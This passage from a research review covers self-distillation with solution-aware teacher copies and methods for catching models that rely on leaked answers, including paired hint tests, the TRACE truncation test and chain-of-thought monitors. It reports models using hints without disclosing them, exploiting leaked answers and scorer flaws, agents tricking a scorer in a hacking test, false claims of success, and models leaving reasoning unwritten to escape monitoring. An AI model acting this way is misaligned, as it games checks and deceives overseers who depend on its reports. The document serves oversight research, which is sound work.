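A signal that fails to locate errors can still improve training. Maniparambil and colleagues trained OLMo-3-7B-Instruct on 320 puzzles and tested it on larger ones. GRPO, the reinforcement learning baseline, scored 50.9%. Adding a term based on GPT-5-mini's critiques raised this by 5.5 points, while a method that used the copy with the solution raised it by 5.8. Combining the two added 9.7 points, or 8.4 when the student wrote its own critiques. In both self-distillation methods, the training signal also depended on whether the final answer was correct, so the copy did not have to identify wrong responses on its own.

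### Teachers that see only the problem

The third stage of the audit tests what students learn from these scores. Qiu and Agarwal trained students with thinking mode off and gave them copies with thinking mode on. One copy received the solution and the other received only the problem. The table shows accuracy after 100 training steps, averaged over five recent mathematics competitions and three training runs.

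| Model | Thinking mode in the test | Untrained (%) | Copy with the solution (%) | Copy with the problem only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Off | 8.7 | 8.5 | 9.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | Off | 16.1 | 28.7 | 43.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | Off | 18.4 | 36.1 | 44.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | On | 36.3 | 41.6 | 39.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | On | 60.4 | 60.3 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | On | 62.5 | 64.6 | 64.5 |

With thinking off, the two larger students did much better when their copy had no solution. With thinking on, the results were almost equal except for the smallest model, which scored 2.6 points higher when its copy had the solution. In the tests with thinking off, students whose copy had the solution were also slightly ahead after 20 steps, but all six students were then scoring below their untrained models, so the solution had only reduced an early loss.

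Qiu and Agarwal call the large gains "reasoning arbitrage" because a model's behaviour in thinking mode improves its responses in non-thinking mode, while the solution adds no new reasoning. When the arrangement was reversed, so that a Qwen3-1.7B student trained with thinking on and its copy had thinking off, the student's accuracy with thinking on fell from 36.3% to 1.3%, even though the copy had the solution.

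They also trained students on problems that the untrained model had failed in all 16 attempts with thinking off. After about 16 passes through the problems, the students still solved them in only 3% to 7% of attempts with thinking off, compared with 62% to 78% with thinking on. Because the problem sets were small, 16 passes meant only about 6 to 30 training updates, so the experiment is weak evidence about what longer training could achieve.

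### Separating the solution's useful part

When the student and the copy use the same mode, they differ at the start only in that the copy has the solution, so any change in the student must come from the solution. With thinking on for both, ordinary self-distillation lowered accuracy by 1.9, 2.6 and 3.6 points for the three model sizes.

Purified self-distillation, a method by Shen and colleagues, improved accuracy in the same setting. It tries to remove the preferences that come from reading a solution, whatever the problem. The model scores the student's text with three different inputs, and the method combines the results into a target for each possible next token v:

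log target(v) = log P(v | problem) + [log P(v | problem, solution) − log P(v | solution)] + constant

The constant makes the probabilities add up to one. The full method also limits extreme values of the bracketed difference.

Suppose the student gives "Wait" a probability of 0.30 after a multiplication, and the copy with the solution gives it 0.03. If the model gives every token the same probability as that copy does when it has the solution but not the problem, the bracketed difference is zero. The target for "Wait" then stays at 0.30, and the student keeps checking its work as often as before. The target can change only where the model's probabilities depend on having the problem and solution together.

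After 100 steps, the purified method raised accuracy by 1.9, 0.7 and 1.6 points. For Qwen3 it also used a different loss, but a test with OLMo-3-7B-Think changed only the target. In that test, the untrained model scored 55.8%, the student trained on the ordinary target 52.4% and the student trained on the purified target 58.5%. The copy's scores can therefore contain something useful, even if their overall size does not indicate errors. Running the purified method with another problem's solution would show whether the benefit depends on having the right one.

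### Corrections the student can predict but not use

In the fourth stage, Qiu and Agarwal used a stronger model to supply the diagnosis that the copy lacked. The stronger model marked an error in the student's response and wrote an instruction for fixing it. The copy used this instruction and the solution to write a correction, and the student trained on the corrections that were right and made sense on their own.

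The student became better at predicting such corrections on new questions. But when it had to continue from an error itself, all the versions trained on corrections did worse than ordinary self-distillation. Replacing all of the ordinary training with corrections also lowered accuracy on the five competitions, by 7.3 points for the 4B model and 2.4 for the 8B model. This was a small pilot with 25 and 20 test questions, and the untrained models already solved 86% to 92% of them, which left little room for improvement. Still, the results suggest that a correct diagnosis is not enough if the student cannot produce one itself at the right moment.

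### When divergence at errors predicts learning

A third study, *Predicting Privileged Information Effectiveness for On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Zou, Penaloza and colleagues, 2026), seems to contradict these results, because it found that divergence at errors does predict how well a student will learn. The agents in this study acted over many steps in a simulated household, a set of apps controlled by code, or customer service for an online shop. The privileged information was a record of a successful attempt at the task or a hint derived from one, in 16 versions.

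Their measure, error-step contrast, starts with another model that marks the faulty steps in failed attempts. For each step, it calculates how much the privileged information lowers the probability of the student's tokens:

d = average of max(0, log S − log T) over the tokens in the step

S and T are the probabilities that the student and the copy give to the token the student wrote. The contrast is the average of d at the marked steps minus the average of d at the same position in other attempts at the same task. A positive value means that the copy's probabilities are lower, relative to the student's, at errors than at comparable steps.

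Zou and colleagues compared this contrast with accuracy after training in nine combinations of student and task. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two measures produce the same order, was positive in all nine but ranged from 0.10 to 0.94. The copy's own improvement from seeing the information, a form of the oracle's lead, predicted accuracy less consistently, with correlations between −0.56 and 0.96. The overall size of the divergence correlated positively with accuracy in eight combinations but strongly negatively in the ninth.

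The copy's lead can be useless for predicting what a student will learn. In one version of the household game, the final observation revealed a passcode, and the score depended only on submitting it. A copy with the passcode in its prompt succeeded in 98.1% of attempts, but a student trained by that copy learned nothing, much like the student in *PAST* whose teacher knew the last random bit. When the copy had a full record of the task, replacing the correct passcode with a false one changed the copy's lead by 25 points but hardly affected what the student learned.

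Leaked information can also hurt the copy. One record ended with the agent putting a pepper shaker on the countertop, and a model that had read it began by trying to put down the shaker before picking it up. With records of this type, the small non-thinking model started with the final action in more than half of its attempts. Its success with the record in view thus understated how much a model could learn from the record.

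Zou and colleagues' results are compatible with an AUROC near 0.5 because the contrast averages over many errors that another model has already located, whereas a detector must distinguish individual cases. Suppose a score averages 51 at errors and 50 elsewhere, with a standard deviation of 10 for both. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, the AUROC is only about 0.53, so the score is almost useless for finding an individual error. Over 10,000 independent errors, however, the average has a standard error of about 0.1, so the difference of 1 is easy to detect. A researcher could use that difference to compare kinds of privileged information before training.

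The tasks also differ. A household record shows where the pepper shaker is, which the student cannot infer from the instructions, and an unsuitable command may differ visibly from the recorded one. In mathematics, a correct argument can look unlike the supplied solution, and a wrong one can resemble it for many lines. The record's content mattered much more in the household game than the solution's content usually did in mathematics. In the game, a student reached 87.9% when its copy was given the right record, 34.8% when the copy was given another task's record, and 10.4% before training.

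Another comparison suggests that the subject matters. Qiu and Agarwal cite work by Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in which token scores separated right from wrong responses on biology questions but were close to chance on AIME problems. Training also worked on the biology questions but trailed ordinary reinforcement learning on AIME.

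## Oversight: using answer hints to detect undisclosed reliance on an answer

A copy of a model that has read the solution is a poor judge of where a student goes wrong, but an overseer can still use it as a known example of how a model behaves when it does not need its own reasoning to reach the answer. If a model under audit behaves the same way on problems it should have had to work out, it may have picked up the answer from its prompt or found a flaw in the scoring. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that METR and Redwood Research found that OpenAI agents in a hacking test developed a general cheat within four hours, then worked for days on tricking the scorer into accepting it.

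Here a model is suspect when it closely matches the oracle, whereas in visual question answering it was suspect when it performed far worse than the oracle.

### The same question with and without a hint

A paired hint test asks a model the same question twice, once plainly and once with a suggestion about the answer. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran such a test on multiple-choice questions in four steps. The model first answers the plain question. It then answers again with a hint that points to a wrong option, chosen at random. The hint counts as an influence only if the model changes its answer and the new answer is the hinted one. For those cases alone, a judge reads the model's reasoning and decides whether it acknowledges the hint. Two rates follow:

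influence rate = influenced responses / all hinted responses

acknowledgement rate = influenced responses that acknowledge the hint / influenced responses

Suppose 30 of 100 hinted responses switch to the hinted option, and the reasoning acknowledges the hint in 21 of those 30. The influence rate is then 30% and the acknowledgement rate is 70%. In the other nine, a reader would find an argument for a wrong answer and no sign that the answer came from the hint.

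The best-known results come from *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025), which used six kinds of hint on questions from GPQA and from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the cases where one had influenced it, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%.

Young extended the test to 12 open-weight reasoning models, with 498 questions and the same six kinds of hint. Two classifiers judged the reasoning. The stricter one, a Claude model, checked whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The other counted any response with a phrase such as "the professor believes" as acknowledging the hint, and passed the rest to three language models for a vote. The table covers the five kinds of hint that consist of text.

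| What the hint claims | Switches to the hinted answer | Acknowledged, stricter judge (%) | Acknowledged, phrase search and vote (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5 | 68.6 |
| A Stanford professor favours this option | 2,034 | 53.9 | 97.3 |
| Tags in the prompt list this option as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9 | 60.4 |
| The automatic grader expects this option | 2,829 | 77.7 | 80.6 |
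| Somebody obtained the answer key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4 | 88.4 |

Under the stricter judge, the models acknowledged 69.7% of influential hints overall, with rates ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained almost none of the variation. For example, QwQ and OLMo-3.1-Think both have 32 billion parameters, but their rates were 56.3% and 81.0%.

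DeepSeek-R1 reached 74.8%, nearly double the earlier figure of 39% for the same model. Young's hints were more explicit, the judge's criteria were broader, and the model may have changed between the studies. Both studies show that models sometimes rely on a hint without disclosing it, but the measured rate depends as much on the hints and the judge as on the model.

Results for the professor hint depend heavily on the judge. Nearly every influenced response mentioned the professor, but the stricter judge found that only about half depended on the professor's opinion. A model might note the opinion and then give its own argument for the same option, and a reader cannot tell from the text whether that argument or the professor's opinion produced the answer. Even a passing mention still helps a human reviewer because it shows where to look.

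Young also searched the reasoning and the final replies separately for hint-related keywords. The keywords appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the replies. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young interprets the gap as systematic suppression. A simpler explanation is that short replies leave out most of the reasoning, whether or not it concerns the hint. Either way, an overseer who sees only the replies would miss most of the acknowledgements.

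### Switches that the hint did not cause

A model can also switch to the hinted option by chance, since any change to a prompt may change the answer, and it would then have nothing to acknowledge. Young's sixth hint gives a rough idea of how often this happens, because it made no claim about the answer and only reordered the options so that the target came first. This hint produced 186 switches, compared with 650 for the hint about an earlier conversation. If 186 of those 650 switches would have happened anyway, and none of them came with an acknowledgement, the acknowledgement rate among the rest would be about 50% instead of 35.5%. The estimate is crude because some models may favour the first option. A proper content control would replace the hint with an irrelevant sentence of the same length, but all 41,832 of Young's runs were either plain or hinted.

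Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, deal with chance by calculating how many answers the hint must have caused. In their example, a model guesses among four options, so it picks the one that the hint will name 25% of the time. With the hint, it follows the suggestion 80% of the time and otherwise guesses. It then gives the hinted answer in

0.80 + 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.85

of its responses. The hint is responsible for 0.80 / 0.85, or 94%, of these answers. But the overseer observes only the totals of 0.25 and 0.85, and can be sure of no more than

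(0.85 − 0.25) / 0.85 = 71%

Guan and colleagues therefore give a monitor the maximum sensitivity score if it flags at least 71% of the hinted answers. The ambiguity disappears if the model never gives the hinted answer without the hint, so they recommend open-ended questions, where a model is unlikely to reach the hinted answer by itself.

Guan and colleagues' score also penalises false alarms. They always tell the monitor that the model saw a hint, even when the model did not, so the monitor has to judge from the model's output. They also wrote responses by hand that mention a hint but reach the answer independently, and the monitor rarely flagged them. They ask only whether a monitor can recognise the hint's influence, so the reasoning need not be a complete record of how the model reached its answer.

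Undisclosed influences also occur without artificial hints from experimenters. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) uses ordinary benchmark questions to look for models that justify the same answer to contradictory questions. A model might answer "yes" when asked whether one river is longer than another and "yes" again when the rivers are swapped, with a different argument each time. At least one of the arguments cannot be the reason for the answer. Reasoning models did better than others on such tests but still failed some.

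### Cutting the reasoning short

Most hint tests use wrong hints, but a leaked answer is usually right. Models seem to acknowledge correct hints much less often. Young cites experiments by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints on logic puzzles 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. Young also reports that when models learned to exploit hints through reinforcement learning, Chen, Benton and colleagues found acknowledgements in under 2% of cases. An overseer therefore needs a test that doesn't depend on the model admitting it used the answer.

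Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, assume that a model exploits a loophole because doing so is easier than solving the problem, so it should be able to give the rewarded answer long before its written reasoning ends. Their test, TRACE, cuts the reasoning at several points and makes the model answer immediately each time. For mathematics, they sampled five answers at each cut and recorded the share that earned the reward. The score is the area under the curve of that share plotted against the fraction of reasoning kept.

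Here is an invented example with five cuts. The reference run comes from a model that has the answer in its prompt and is known to use it.

| Reasoning kept | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model without access to the answer | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.275 |
| Reference run with the answer | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.950 |
| Audited model | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.825 |

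To find the area, take the average of each pair of neighbouring values, multiply it by the distance between the cuts, and add the results. For the audited model, this gives

0.25 × (0.6 + 0.8 + 0.9 + 1.0) = 0.825

All three models earn the full reward when they finish, so their final scores would not distinguish them. The areas show that the audited model, much like the reference run, hardly needed its reasoning.

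Wang and colleagues trained models to have a known shortcut by using reinforcement learning in deliberately flawed environments. In one, the correct answer appeared before each mathematics problem and looked like the problem's number. In another, the scoring program accepted any negative number as correct. They counted a model as exploiting the flaw once it earned more reward than a model trained without the flaw. To label individual responses in the first environment, they replaced the answer in the prompt with a wrong one. If the model then failed, its original success had depended on the leaked answer.

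In one problem, a horse moves around a chessboard like a knight, earning two carrots each time it lands on a black square and paying one for each move. The prompt began with "0", the leaked answer. The model calculated that the horse would earn 128 carrots and pay 126, leaving 2, but then concluded that the maximum was 0. The model never mentions the number at the start of the prompt in its reasoning, and a reader could easily mistake the last step for a careless slip.

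As a model learned to exploit the leaked answers, its TRACE score rose sharply, while the score of a model trained without them stayed low. Reasoning length did not distinguish the two models, and neither did KL divergence from the starting model, which grew in both.

### Detection compared with reading the reasoning

Wang and colleagues compared TRACE with a monitor, a separate language model that read the full reasoning and judged whether the response really solved the problem. They measured detection by F1, which combines precision P (the share of flagged responses that used the shortcut) and recall R (the share of shortcut responses that the method flagged):

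F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

For a three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained on leaked answers, TRACE reached an F1 near 1.0 in mathematics, while the monitor levelled off at about 0.7. On programming problems, where the prompt contained a complete solution, TRACE scored 0.6 and the monitor less than 0.1. When only a quarter of the mathematics problems had leaked answers, or only half had the scoring flaw, TRACE's F1 still rose above 0.8 and stayed higher than the monitor's.

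Guan and colleagues advise against F1 because it depends on how common the behaviour is. If half of the responses used the shortcut, a method that flagged every response would have a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67. Compared with that 0.67, the monitor's 0.7 in mathematics is close to useless, and TRACE's 0.6 on programming problems is modest despite its large lead.

The monitors, Qwen2.5 models with 72 billion parameters for mathematics and 32 billion for programming, were also weak by current standards. The mathematics monitor mostly looked for logical errors, so it would find fewer in a stronger model's more convincing reasoning. Wang and colleagues did find that larger monitors caught more shortcuts and that stronger models' shortcuts were harder to catch.

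Reading a model's reasoning is a better way to detect a shortcut when the model has to reason to use it. In another experiment, the prompt contained an expression such as 3 × 3 + 3 instead of the answer 12. The model had to work out the expression, and the larger monitor could often find the calculation in its reasoning. TRACE is most useful for shortcuts that require no intermediate steps, so the two methods can complement each other.

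TRACE also doesn't require the overseer to guess the shortcut in advance. It needs only the scoring program used to train the model, including its flaws. Wang and colleagues sorted responses into two groups by their scores and asked a language model what distinguished the problems in each group, and it correctly identified the leaked problem numbers. This was an easy version of the task, however, because they had already mentioned in the instructions that the suspicious cases typically had hints at the beginning.

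### Honest reasons for an early answer

A high TRACE score shows that the model could have answered early, but there may be an innocent explanation, because many reasoning models keep checking their work after finding the answer. Suppose a model solves a problem after 1,000 tokens and spends another 4,000 on checks. It could answer correctly a fifth of the way through its reasoning, so its score is about 0.8. If it stopped after 1,100 tokens, the same solution would score about 0.09. Students of a copy of the model that has read the solution tend to check less, so they might look more honest on this test only because they write less after finding the answer.

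Wang and colleagues usually set the threshold at the model's average score before training. They suggest measuring how much training raises the score on problems without loopholes and adjusting the threshold accordingly. Using the pre-training score assumes that the model did not already exploit leaked answers. If it did, the threshold will be too high and the test will miss some cases. A small set of problems that people have checked for leaks would provide a safer baseline.

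Guessing is another innocent explanation. At every cut, a model that guesses earns the reward a quarter of the time on a four-option question and half the time on a yes/no question. Wang and colleagues observed that models trained on multiple-choice questions and on knights-and-knaves puzzles relied less on their written reasoning. They designed the test for problems with open-ended answers that a model can reach only by working through several steps.

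A model may also remember the problem or be able to solve it quickly. Replacing the leaked answer with a wrong one helps distinguish these cases from reliance on the leak, because a model that copies the answer will now give the wrong one, while a model that knows the solution will usually still be correct. The overseer has to know where the leak is, so this check works best after a high score has prompted a search for it. If the model remembers the answer from its training data, there is no leaked answer in the prompt to replace, so the overseer has to change the problem itself, for instance by using different numbers.

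A reference run with the answer in the prompt is easy to add, and it shows how large the area under the curve can get on a given problem. If the audited model's ordinary curve is almost the same, the supplied answer added little to what the model could already produce. An overseer cannot tell from this comparison whether the cause is a leak, memory or a quick calculation. The comparison is also valid only if the reference run uses the answer, which the overseer can check by supplying a wrong one.

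### Reasoning that models do not write down

TRACE depends on an honest model needing its written reasoning, an assumption that is becoming less reliable. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. The UK institute's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than expected. In one of the institute's tests, models had to solve mathematics problems without writing any steps. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. For models tested earlier, the limit was problems that would take such a student about 6 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

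On any problem that a model can solve without written reasoning, its curve starts near 1 whether or not it has taken a shortcut. If a model solves 90% of a problem set without written reasoning, and writing more never makes its answers worse, its average area under the curve is at least 0.90, so a shortcut can raise it by at most 0.10. A comparison with the model before training cannot reveal a large difference either if that model already solved most of the problems without writing anything.

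The overseer could select only problems that the model fails when it has to answer immediately. But for a model like GPT-6 Astra, those problems must be much harder than the ones needed for its predecessors, and they must also have reliable answers and be absent from the training data. Even then, the model might do part of the work without writing it down, which would make its curve rise earlier than expected from the visible steps.

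This ability seems to come with general progress. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models reasoned better without written steps if their base models were better at predicting text. Some architecture changes also improved this kind of reasoning. The study's two measures are imperfect proxies for monitorability, but OpenAI concludes from them that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

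Developers still have some control over how much a model writes. Guan and colleagues found that monitoring generally worked better when the reasoning was longer. A smaller model that reasoned at length could often match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor, although it needed more computation. Longer reasoning helps an overseer only if it includes the steps that led to the answer, and a model that already has the answer can write at length without including them.

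Even when a model leaves some of its reasoning unwritten, an overseer can measure how often it follows a hint by comparing its answers with and without the hint. The model's acknowledgements of the hint are less dependable, because copying an answer takes no steps that the model would have to write down. Guan and colleagues saw a similar problem in tasks that were impossible because tools or essential information were missing. Some models falsely reported success without any sign in their reasoning that they were about to, perhaps because such a claim takes no planning. The UK institute also found that recent models were better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when instructed to, though few could keep this up over tens of thousands of words. It has no figures on how often models do this in ordinary use.

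A monitor can look for missing steps in problems whose correct solution requires a known idea. In an example from Guan and colleagues, an unstable particle called a muon travels 1,000 metres and lasts two millionths of a second by its own clock. Dividing the distance by the time gives 500,000 kilometres per second, which is faster than light. Finding the correct speed, about 257,000 kilometres per second, requires some form of relativity, such as the rule that moving clocks run slow. Human experts listed the possible routes to the answer, and the monitor checks whether the model's reasoning contains at least one. If a model answers correctly and the monitor finds none, the model may have done the decisive step without writing it down, remembered the answer, or found a route the experts had not considered.
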